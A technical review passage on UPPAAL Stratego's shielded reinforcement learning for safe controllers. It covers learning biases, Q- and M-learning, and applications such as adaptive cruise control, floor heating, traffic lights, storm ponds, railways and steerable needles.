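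A designer could also penalize the learner for unsafe behaviour instead of using a shield. Brorholt and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, training ten controllers for each setting and testing each one on 1,000 runs. Larger penalties made the controllers safer but didn't guarantee safety. Unshielded controllers trained with low penalties achieved the lowest costs of all, but by breaking the safety rule. Even with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the bouncing ball come to rest, a learned strategy still sometimes let it stop.

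*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with different software. In a grid world with lava, shielded learners earned high rewards early in training and made few unsafe moves. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it made unsafe moves throughout training.

Adding a shield after training is still useful when the controller already exists. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds one at deployment, because a robot may have trained without safety limits or in a simulator that doesn't match the real world. The paper notes that such a shield may force the robot to take safe but inferior actions.

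### When cheap runs mislead

The second step of the 2014 loop is its weak point, because a run can have a low cost for reasons unrelated to the controller's choices. Jensen and Taankvist give a simple example in which half of all runs finish immediately, without any decision, and the other half reach a choice between finishing after 1 time unit and after 100. If the tool keeps the fastest half of the runs, it keeps only those that never reached the choice, so it learns nothing about that choice. The expected time then stays at 25.25 when it could be 0.5. The 2014 implementation avoids this by ranking runs separately for each location, using only the cost from that location on.

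That isn't always enough. In another of their examples, process A is busy until time 10 and then needs a resource for an instant. Process B arrives at a random time before 10 and needs the same resource for 7.5 time units. B should start at once if it arrives before time 5, and otherwise let A go first. But whatever the controller does, late arrivals have less time left to run, so they made up most of the cheapest tenth of the runs. Waiting is right for late arrivals, so the tool learned a strategy in which B almost always waits.

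Jensen and Taankvist changed the filter to account for each process's progress, and the tool then gave a switching point of 5.2. The new filter assumes that further progress never increases the expected remaining time. This holds for these scheduling problems but not for priced timed games in general.

Chance causes a similar error. Suppose action a always has a cost of 10, while b has a cost of 0 one time in five and 100 otherwise. If the controller tries both equally often, the lowest-cost tenth of the runs will all be runs where b had a cost of 0, and the learner will prefer b even though its average cost is 80. Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues (2019) believe this optimistic bias explains why the older algorithms failed to converge on some models. In *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, they replaced those algorithms with two that learn from every run.

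### Q-learning and M-learning

Both new algorithms divide the state space into regions and estimate, for each region and action, the expected cost from there to the end. This estimate is the Q-value. After each simulated run, Q-learning works backwards through the steps and updates

Q ← (1 − 1/F) · Q + (1/F) · (cost of this step + lowest Q-value in the next region)

F counts the visits up to a fixed limit. Jaeger and colleagues set the limit to 2, so each new observation makes up half of the updated estimate and older ones quickly lose weight. Actions with low Q-values are more likely in the next run, and the final strategy takes the action with the lowest Q-value in each state.

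M-learning first builds an approximate model by recording how often each action leads from one region to another and at what average cost. It then computes the Q-values from this model. It uses all past runs, but it adapts more slowly when the regions change.

The tool starts with a single region for each action and divides it as it learns. For each variable in each region, it keeps a possible cut and tracks the mean and variance of the costs on either side. If the two sides keep differing, it makes the cut. It doesn't have to store the runs, so learning doesn't slow down as the number of runs grows.

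A small example shows the kind of threshold the cuts have to locate. A clock x starts at 0 and has to get above 9. In each round, the controller either resets x to 0 at no cost or keeps its current value at a cost of 15. The clock then advances from that value to a random point between it and 10, at a cost of 2 per unit. Choosing at random costs 81.73 on average. The learned strategy resets x when it is at most 4.8 and otherwise keeps its value, for a cost of 48.16.

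Jaeger and colleagues compared the algorithms on several larger models, repeating each experiment 50 times. These are the median costs after 10,000 training runs:

| Model | Best 2014 algorithm | Q-learning | M-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bouncing ball | 160 | 40 | 39 |
| Three bouncing balls | 9,283 | 128 | 250 |
| Floor heating, rooms 1–5 | 310 | 278 | 267 |
| Highway, three cars | 6 | 8 | 14 |
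| Highway, four cars | 71 | 22 | 12 |

The comparison favoured the older algorithms, which could check their strategies during training, and the table shows only the best of them for each model. They still did badly on the bouncing balls. On the three-car highway they kept a small lead, but their median cost had been 0 after 100 runs, so more training made them worse. Q-learning needed 50 to 70% of the older algorithms' computing time. M-learning usually needed 70 to 85%, but on the highway models it took up to five times as long as Q-learning.

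Current versions of Stratego use these region splits for continuous variables. The user can also restrict the learner to some of the variables, which speeds up training and gives simpler strategies. According to the UPPAAL documentation, such a strategy may not converge to an optimal one.

### How near is "near-optimal"?

Stratego doesn't report how far a learned strategy is from the optimum. David and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such an estimate would be useful but very difficult to obtain, since it is hard to get even for much simpler scheduling problems.

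Jaeger and colleagues show that, for any division of the state space into regions, the most and least favourable transitions between regions give a lower and an upper bound on the optimal cost. With three regions in the one-clock example, the bounds are 23.6 and 152. The bounds converge to the optimal cost as the regions shrink, provided that runs have a bounded number of steps and that costs and transition probabilities vary continuously. But computing the bounds requires the exact extremes of those probabilities, which no algorithm can find for stochastic hybrid systems in general. The tool therefore relies on simulation, and Jaeger and colleagues leave open whether their method of splitting regions during learning always converges.

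The 2014 paper claims that its method converges to the optimal strategy if the controller is "non-lazy", which means it either acts at once or waits until the environment moves. This restriction does no harm in the scheduling problems, where some non-lazy strategy is always optimal, but in other models it can rule out the best strategy. Jensen and Taankvist describe a model in which the penalty for acting is 2 while a clock is at most 1, drops to 1 between 1 and 2, and then returns to 2. A controller that arrives early should wait until the clock passes 1 and then act, which a non-lazy controller can't do. The convergence claim is doubtful even for non-lazy controllers, since the filter misled the tool on a scheduling problem and the 2019 experiments on the bouncing balls showed no sign of convergence.

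The 2014 paper also describes a final step that approximates the learned strategy with zones. This step would have let users of the 2015 tool check learned strategies symbolically, for example to find the worst possible completion time. The conversion would have been simple for splitting trees, which already divide the clock values into boxes, but Jensen and Taankvist note that they had not implemented it.

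## Applying the method: cruise control and later users

In 2015, Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist used Stratego to design an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. UPPAAL publishes the model and its queries as a worked example.

### Following the car in front

The controller drives a car called Ego, and the environment drives the car ahead, called Front. Once a second, each chooses an acceleration that makes its car speed up, hold its speed or brake. The cars can also end up driving backwards. The controller chooses first, so in the game the environment can pick the worst possible response. The distance between the cars must stay above 5.

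The model contains this distance twice. One version is a whole number, which the model updates every second:

new distance = old distance + (old relative speed + new relative speed) / 2

Relative speed here means Front's speed minus Ego's. The model stores the distance between the cars both as a whole number and as a continuous value that follows a differential equation. The safety analysis uses only the whole number, because it ignores continuous quantities that the model uses only for measurement.

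If Ego chooses its accelerations at random, the distance falls to 5 or less within 100 seconds in about 85% of simulated runs. The user then asks for a safe strategy:

`strategy safe = control: A[] distance > 5`

The tool finds a safe strategy. The designers also used symbolic checking to find the smallest distance between Ego and Front that can occur under this strategy at each relative speed. When Ego is catching up with Front, that distance grows with the square of the closing speed, as braking distances do.

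The safe strategy also lets Ego fall far behind or even reverse away from Front. To make it keep up, the designers added a cost `D`, which accumulates the continuous distance over time:

`strategy safeFast = minE (D) [<=100]: <> time >= 100 under safe`

Learning cut the average distance from 138 to 24. Relative speeds ranged from −22 to 30 under the safe strategy, but stayed between −4 and 4 after learning. The 138 and the 33 minutes for the safe trip to Sydney are both for controllers that pick randomly among safe actions.

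### Between one second and the next

The proof covers the distance only as a whole number and only once a second. At those moments the two versions agreed exactly in simulation, as one would expect, since the formula is exact if both cars hold their accelerations for the whole second.

Between those moments the cars can be closer. Suppose Ego is closing in at 2 units per second at the start of a second, and Front is pulling away at 2 units per second at the end. The formula gives no change in distance, but halfway through the second the cars were half a unit closer. A dip of that size would be harmless because the distance at the start is a whole number above 5, so it is at least 6. But the proof doesn't limit how large a dip can be. The evidence that the continuous distance also stayed above 5 came from simulated runs.

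Larsen, Adrien Le Coënt, Mikučionis and Taankvist later closed this gap with a set-based Euler method. Euler's method approximates the solution of a differential equation by a series of short straight steps, which introduces an error. The set-based version also bounds that error. It starts from a set of states and produces a box that contains every state the exact solution can pass through. The researchers rounded these boxes to whole numbers so that Tiga could solve the game with them. The resulting strategy was only slightly more cautious than the original.

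In *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) used the corrected model and explained that its guarantee covers the time between decisions and distances that aren't whole numbers. Because of the correction, the model needed seven variables instead of five, and the strategy Stratego produced after learning, a list of states and actions, grew from 1.8 million entries to 5.9 million.

### Heating a house a quarter of an hour at a time

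*Future Mobility & Machine Learning*, a talk by Larsen, Taankvist and colleagues (2017), listed several other uses of UPPAAL to build controllers, including climate control in pig stables, satellite schedules and home lighting. The floor-heating project led to the biggest change in how people use Stratego.

The project concerned a real family house with eleven rooms, each with its own hot-water valve. The existing controller opened a valve when the room was below its target temperature and closed it when above. It ignored the weather forecast and the heat that passes between rooms. A better controller has to choose among 2¹¹ = 2,048 valve settings every 15 minutes, which gives more than four million combinations for the first half hour. Stratego learned sensible settings for only the first two periods and left the heating off after that.

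At TACAS in 2016, the Aalborg group presented a way to avoid this problem. The controller reads the current temperatures, learns a strategy for the next few periods, applies only the strategy's first choice, and starts again from new readings 15 minutes later. In a test with one room and a horizon of five periods, learning each strategy took 4 to 8 seconds. The results were close to those of the best strategy learned for all three days at once.

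In *Uppaal Stratego for Intelligent Traffic Lights*, Eriksen, Huang and colleagues (2017) put the improvement for a model of the whole house at up to almost 60%, measured by how far temperatures were from their targets. In *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, Agesen, Larsen and colleagues then connected Stratego to the heating company's gateway, relay box and one valve, while a computer simulated the house. With weather data from five cities, the new controller reduced the discomfort measure by 38 to 52% and energy use by 2 to 12%.

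Agesen and colleagues describe the first figure as an increase in user satisfaction, but they calculated it from temperatures, not from users' responses. The measure also squares each deviation from the target, so halving it reduces the typical deviation by only about 30%.

These studies used only Stratego's learning half, without a safe strategy to constrain it, so their results include no safety proof. Later work applied the same online method to other heating systems. Hasrat and colleagues built a heat-pump controller for apartments with it, which uses weather forecasts and future electricity prices to weigh comfort against cost.

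### Traffic lights

Eriksen and colleagues applied the online method to an intersection in the Danish town of Køge, which they simulated with a program called SUMO. Every 5 to 8 seconds the controller reads how many cars are approaching. It then learns a strategy for the next 90 seconds and decides whether to extend the green light or change it. They compared it with a fixed timetable and with a controller that uses detector loops in the road. The mean waiting times per car were:

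| Traffic | Fixed timetable | Detector loops | Stratego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak hour | 38 s | 37 s | 13 s |
| 60% of peak | 15 s | 14 s | 11 s |
| 30% of peak | 7 s | 6 s | 8 s |

Most of the gain at peak hour came from the side road. In its worst direction, the average wait fell from 169 seconds with detector loops to 28 seconds with Stratego. Drivers on the main road waited slightly longer with Stratego than with the loops. In light traffic there was little to improve, and Stratego did slightly worse than both alternatives.

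Stratego received simulated radar data on every car near the intersection, whereas the loop controller only registered cars as they crossed certain points. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of better decisions from the effect of better information, and a simpler controller with the same radar might achieve some of the improvement.

Eriksen, Lahrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Signalized Intersections using Machine Learning*, later simulated four intersections along one road, each with its own controller and no communication between them. Average delays, queues and stops fell by 30 to 50% compared with the controllers in use there, without worsening traffic on the side roads. *Coordinated Intelligent Traffic Lights using Uppaal Stratego* coordinates two intersections to give the busiest direction a "green wave", and reports a significant improvement over separate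 controllers.

Stratego produced the 2017 traffic signal controller by learning alone, as it had the heating controller. The available signal phases don't include green in both directions, so Stratego didn't have to prove that the controller avoids it.

### Storm water ponds

Goorden and colleagues studied a pond south of Aarhus that collects rain from a neighbourhood and releases it into a stream. The pond must never overflow. Within that limit, it should stay as full as possible, so that pollutants have more time to sink to the bottom. The controller can change the outlet valve once an hour. The researchers simulated three days of rain based on weather records from September 2019.

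When the water started 100 cm above its permanent level, the existing fixed outlet let the pond overflow in one of ten simulated runs. The learned controller prevented overflow in all ten, but it kept the pond emptier, which raised the pollution cost by 22%. When the water started at its permanent level, the controller lowered that cost by 18%. The controller could also release water faster, at up to 142.5 litres per second, while the fixed outlet releases the permitted 95.

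Goorden and colleagues describe Stratego's usual two steps, computing a safe strategy and then learning within it, but they say in a footnote that they put the no-overflow condition into the learning query. Stratego therefore never computed a safe strategy for the pond, and the evidence that the pond won't overflow comes from simulation. Their warning system has the same limitation. When the water started at 150 cm, the tool found no strategy, and the researchers concluded that none could prevent overflow, although a learning algorithm can fail to find a strategy that exists.

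### Trains, needles and road scenarios

*Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in a Moving Block Railway System*, by Basile, ter Beek and Legay, uses Stratego both to compute a safe strategy and to optimize within it by learning. On most railways, a train may enter a fixed section of track only when the section is free. In a moving-block system, a control centre repeatedly tells each train how far it may go, based on the position of the train ahead. Trains can then run closer together, but a delayed message can leave a train without an up-to-date limit.

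In their simulated model, one train repeatedly chooses whether to advance or stay put. A train that chose at random exceeded its limit in about 12% of runs. Stratego computed a strategy that prevents this, and the researchers confirmed the result with a full symbolic check. Learning then reduced the mean arrival time from 338 to 331 time units, only 2%, because the safe strategy left little room for improvement. The safe strategy also doesn't guarantee that the train ever arrives, since a train that never moves stays within its limit, but about 97% of simulated trains arrived within 500 time units.

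Basile and ter Beek work at a research institute in Pisa and Legay works at a university in Belgium, but Legay also co-wrote the 2014 paper on Stratego's learning method. The team had to simplify an earlier model considerably, because the tool must explore the whole game to compute a safe strategy but not to run simulations. They also ran into faults in the tool that the Aalborg developers had to fix.

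*Online Strategy Synthesis for Safe and Optimized Control of Steerable Needles* (Lehmann, Rogalla and colleagues, 2021) is the most independent example, as its authors all work at Hamburg University of Technology. It describes a program that plans a medical needle's path to a target while avoiding organs and other critical areas. As the needle advances, the program compares its position with the plan. If the needle strays too far, the program updates the model and computes a new strategy. If the force on the needle suggests a critical area ahead, the program pulls the needle back.

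Lehmann and colleagues tested this in 580 runs, using randomly generated needle paths and paths measured with a physical setup. They placed the critical areas around the paths artificially. The needle reached its target in 88% of runs on the random paths and 68% on the measured ones. A failed run may still be safe, because the needle may end up back at its starting point. Each strategy is safe only for the current model, so overall safety also depends on sensing a critical area before the needle enters it.

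*CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) connects UPPAAL to CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios. The researchers, who include Larsen, are from Mälardalen, KTH and Aalborg universities. For each of ten simulated scenarios, the tool took less than 30 seconds to find a strategy that avoids collisions and keeps the car on the road. The researchers had limited these scenarios to ten time units and placed the car near its goal. When they lengthened one scenario, the time needed to compute the safe strategy grew exponentially, while the time needed to learn within it grew only linearly.

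### Fitting a strategy onto a small computer

Controllers in cars and heating systems often run on computers with little memory. Stratego's list of 5.9 million entries for the cruise control is too long for many of these computers. Ashok and colleagues converted the list into a decision tree with 2,713 nodes, which a program can turn into a series of if-statements. The tree gives exactly the same actions as the learned strategy, so it is just as safe and follows Front as closely.

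Standard methods for building decision trees aren't safe here, because they give each leaf the action that suits most of its states. If the car must brake in 2 of a leaf's 10 states but can hold its speed in the other 8, it would hold its speed in all 10. Ashok and colleagues keep splitting until every state in a leaf allows the same actions.

To get an even smaller tree, they simplify the safe strategy before learning. Suppose one leaf allows only braking and its neighbour allows braking or holding speed. The two can merge into a leaf that allows only braking, which is safe in both. Learning then has fewer actions to choose from, so Ego may have to stay further back:

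| Simplification of the safe strategy | Nodes in final tree | Accumulated distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| One round of merging | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| Two rounds of merging | 1,267 | 4,240 |
| Two rounds, and no splitting of groups below 20 states | 1,131 | 14,039 |

The last step removes only 136 nodes and more than triples the accumulated distance. Choosing better tests for the tree is far more effective than removing branches. Ashok and colleagues built a tree with only 25 nodes by testing quantities from the physics of driving, such as how long Front would need to brake to its minimum speed.

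Shields computed on a grid are also large. UPPAAL Coshy merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, which reduced the bouncing-ball shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions.

### Getting the tool

UPPAAL 5 now includes Stratego, so the developers are phasing out the separate Stratego branch. They still offer old Stratego releases, the last from December 2019, but direct users to version 5. The cruise-control model comes with version 5 as a demonstration.

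UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* lists 5.0.0 as the regular release and 5.1.0-beta6 as a development version. Coshy is available as a separate build, the latest from May 2026. The software is free for non-commercial work at institutions that award academic degrees, unless an outside organisation has contracted the work. Companies, national research agencies and private users need a commercial licence. Academic users must register for a key, and the program needs an internet connection to fetch the licence.

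### How permissive strategies became shields

Other researchers were working on similar ideas when Stratego appeared. At TACAS 2015, where Stratego was presented, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the word "shield" for a component that monitors a running system and corrects any output that would break a rule. That year Min Wen, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu proposed essentially Stratego's approach for games without clocks, computing a permissive strategy first and then letting a reinforcement learner optimize within it.

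Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem, Ehlers and Topcu, combined the two ideas in a 2018 paper that made shielding widely known in reinforcement learning. Their shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action the learner has chosen. Stratego had been giving its learner a list of safe actions since 2015.

The Aalborg researchers adopted the word "shield" later. In 2014 they called the set of safe options a "most permissive" strategy, and they still used "permissive" in the 2019 work on decision trees and the 2021 work on ponds. By 2023, Brorholt and colleagues had put "shielded" in the title of their paper on hybrid systems. A year later, Gu and colleagues described UPPAAL's permissive controller as similar to a safety shield. They add that it doesn't require anyone to exclude unsafe actions by hand, which is equally true of the shields that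 Alshiekh and colleagues computed automatically.
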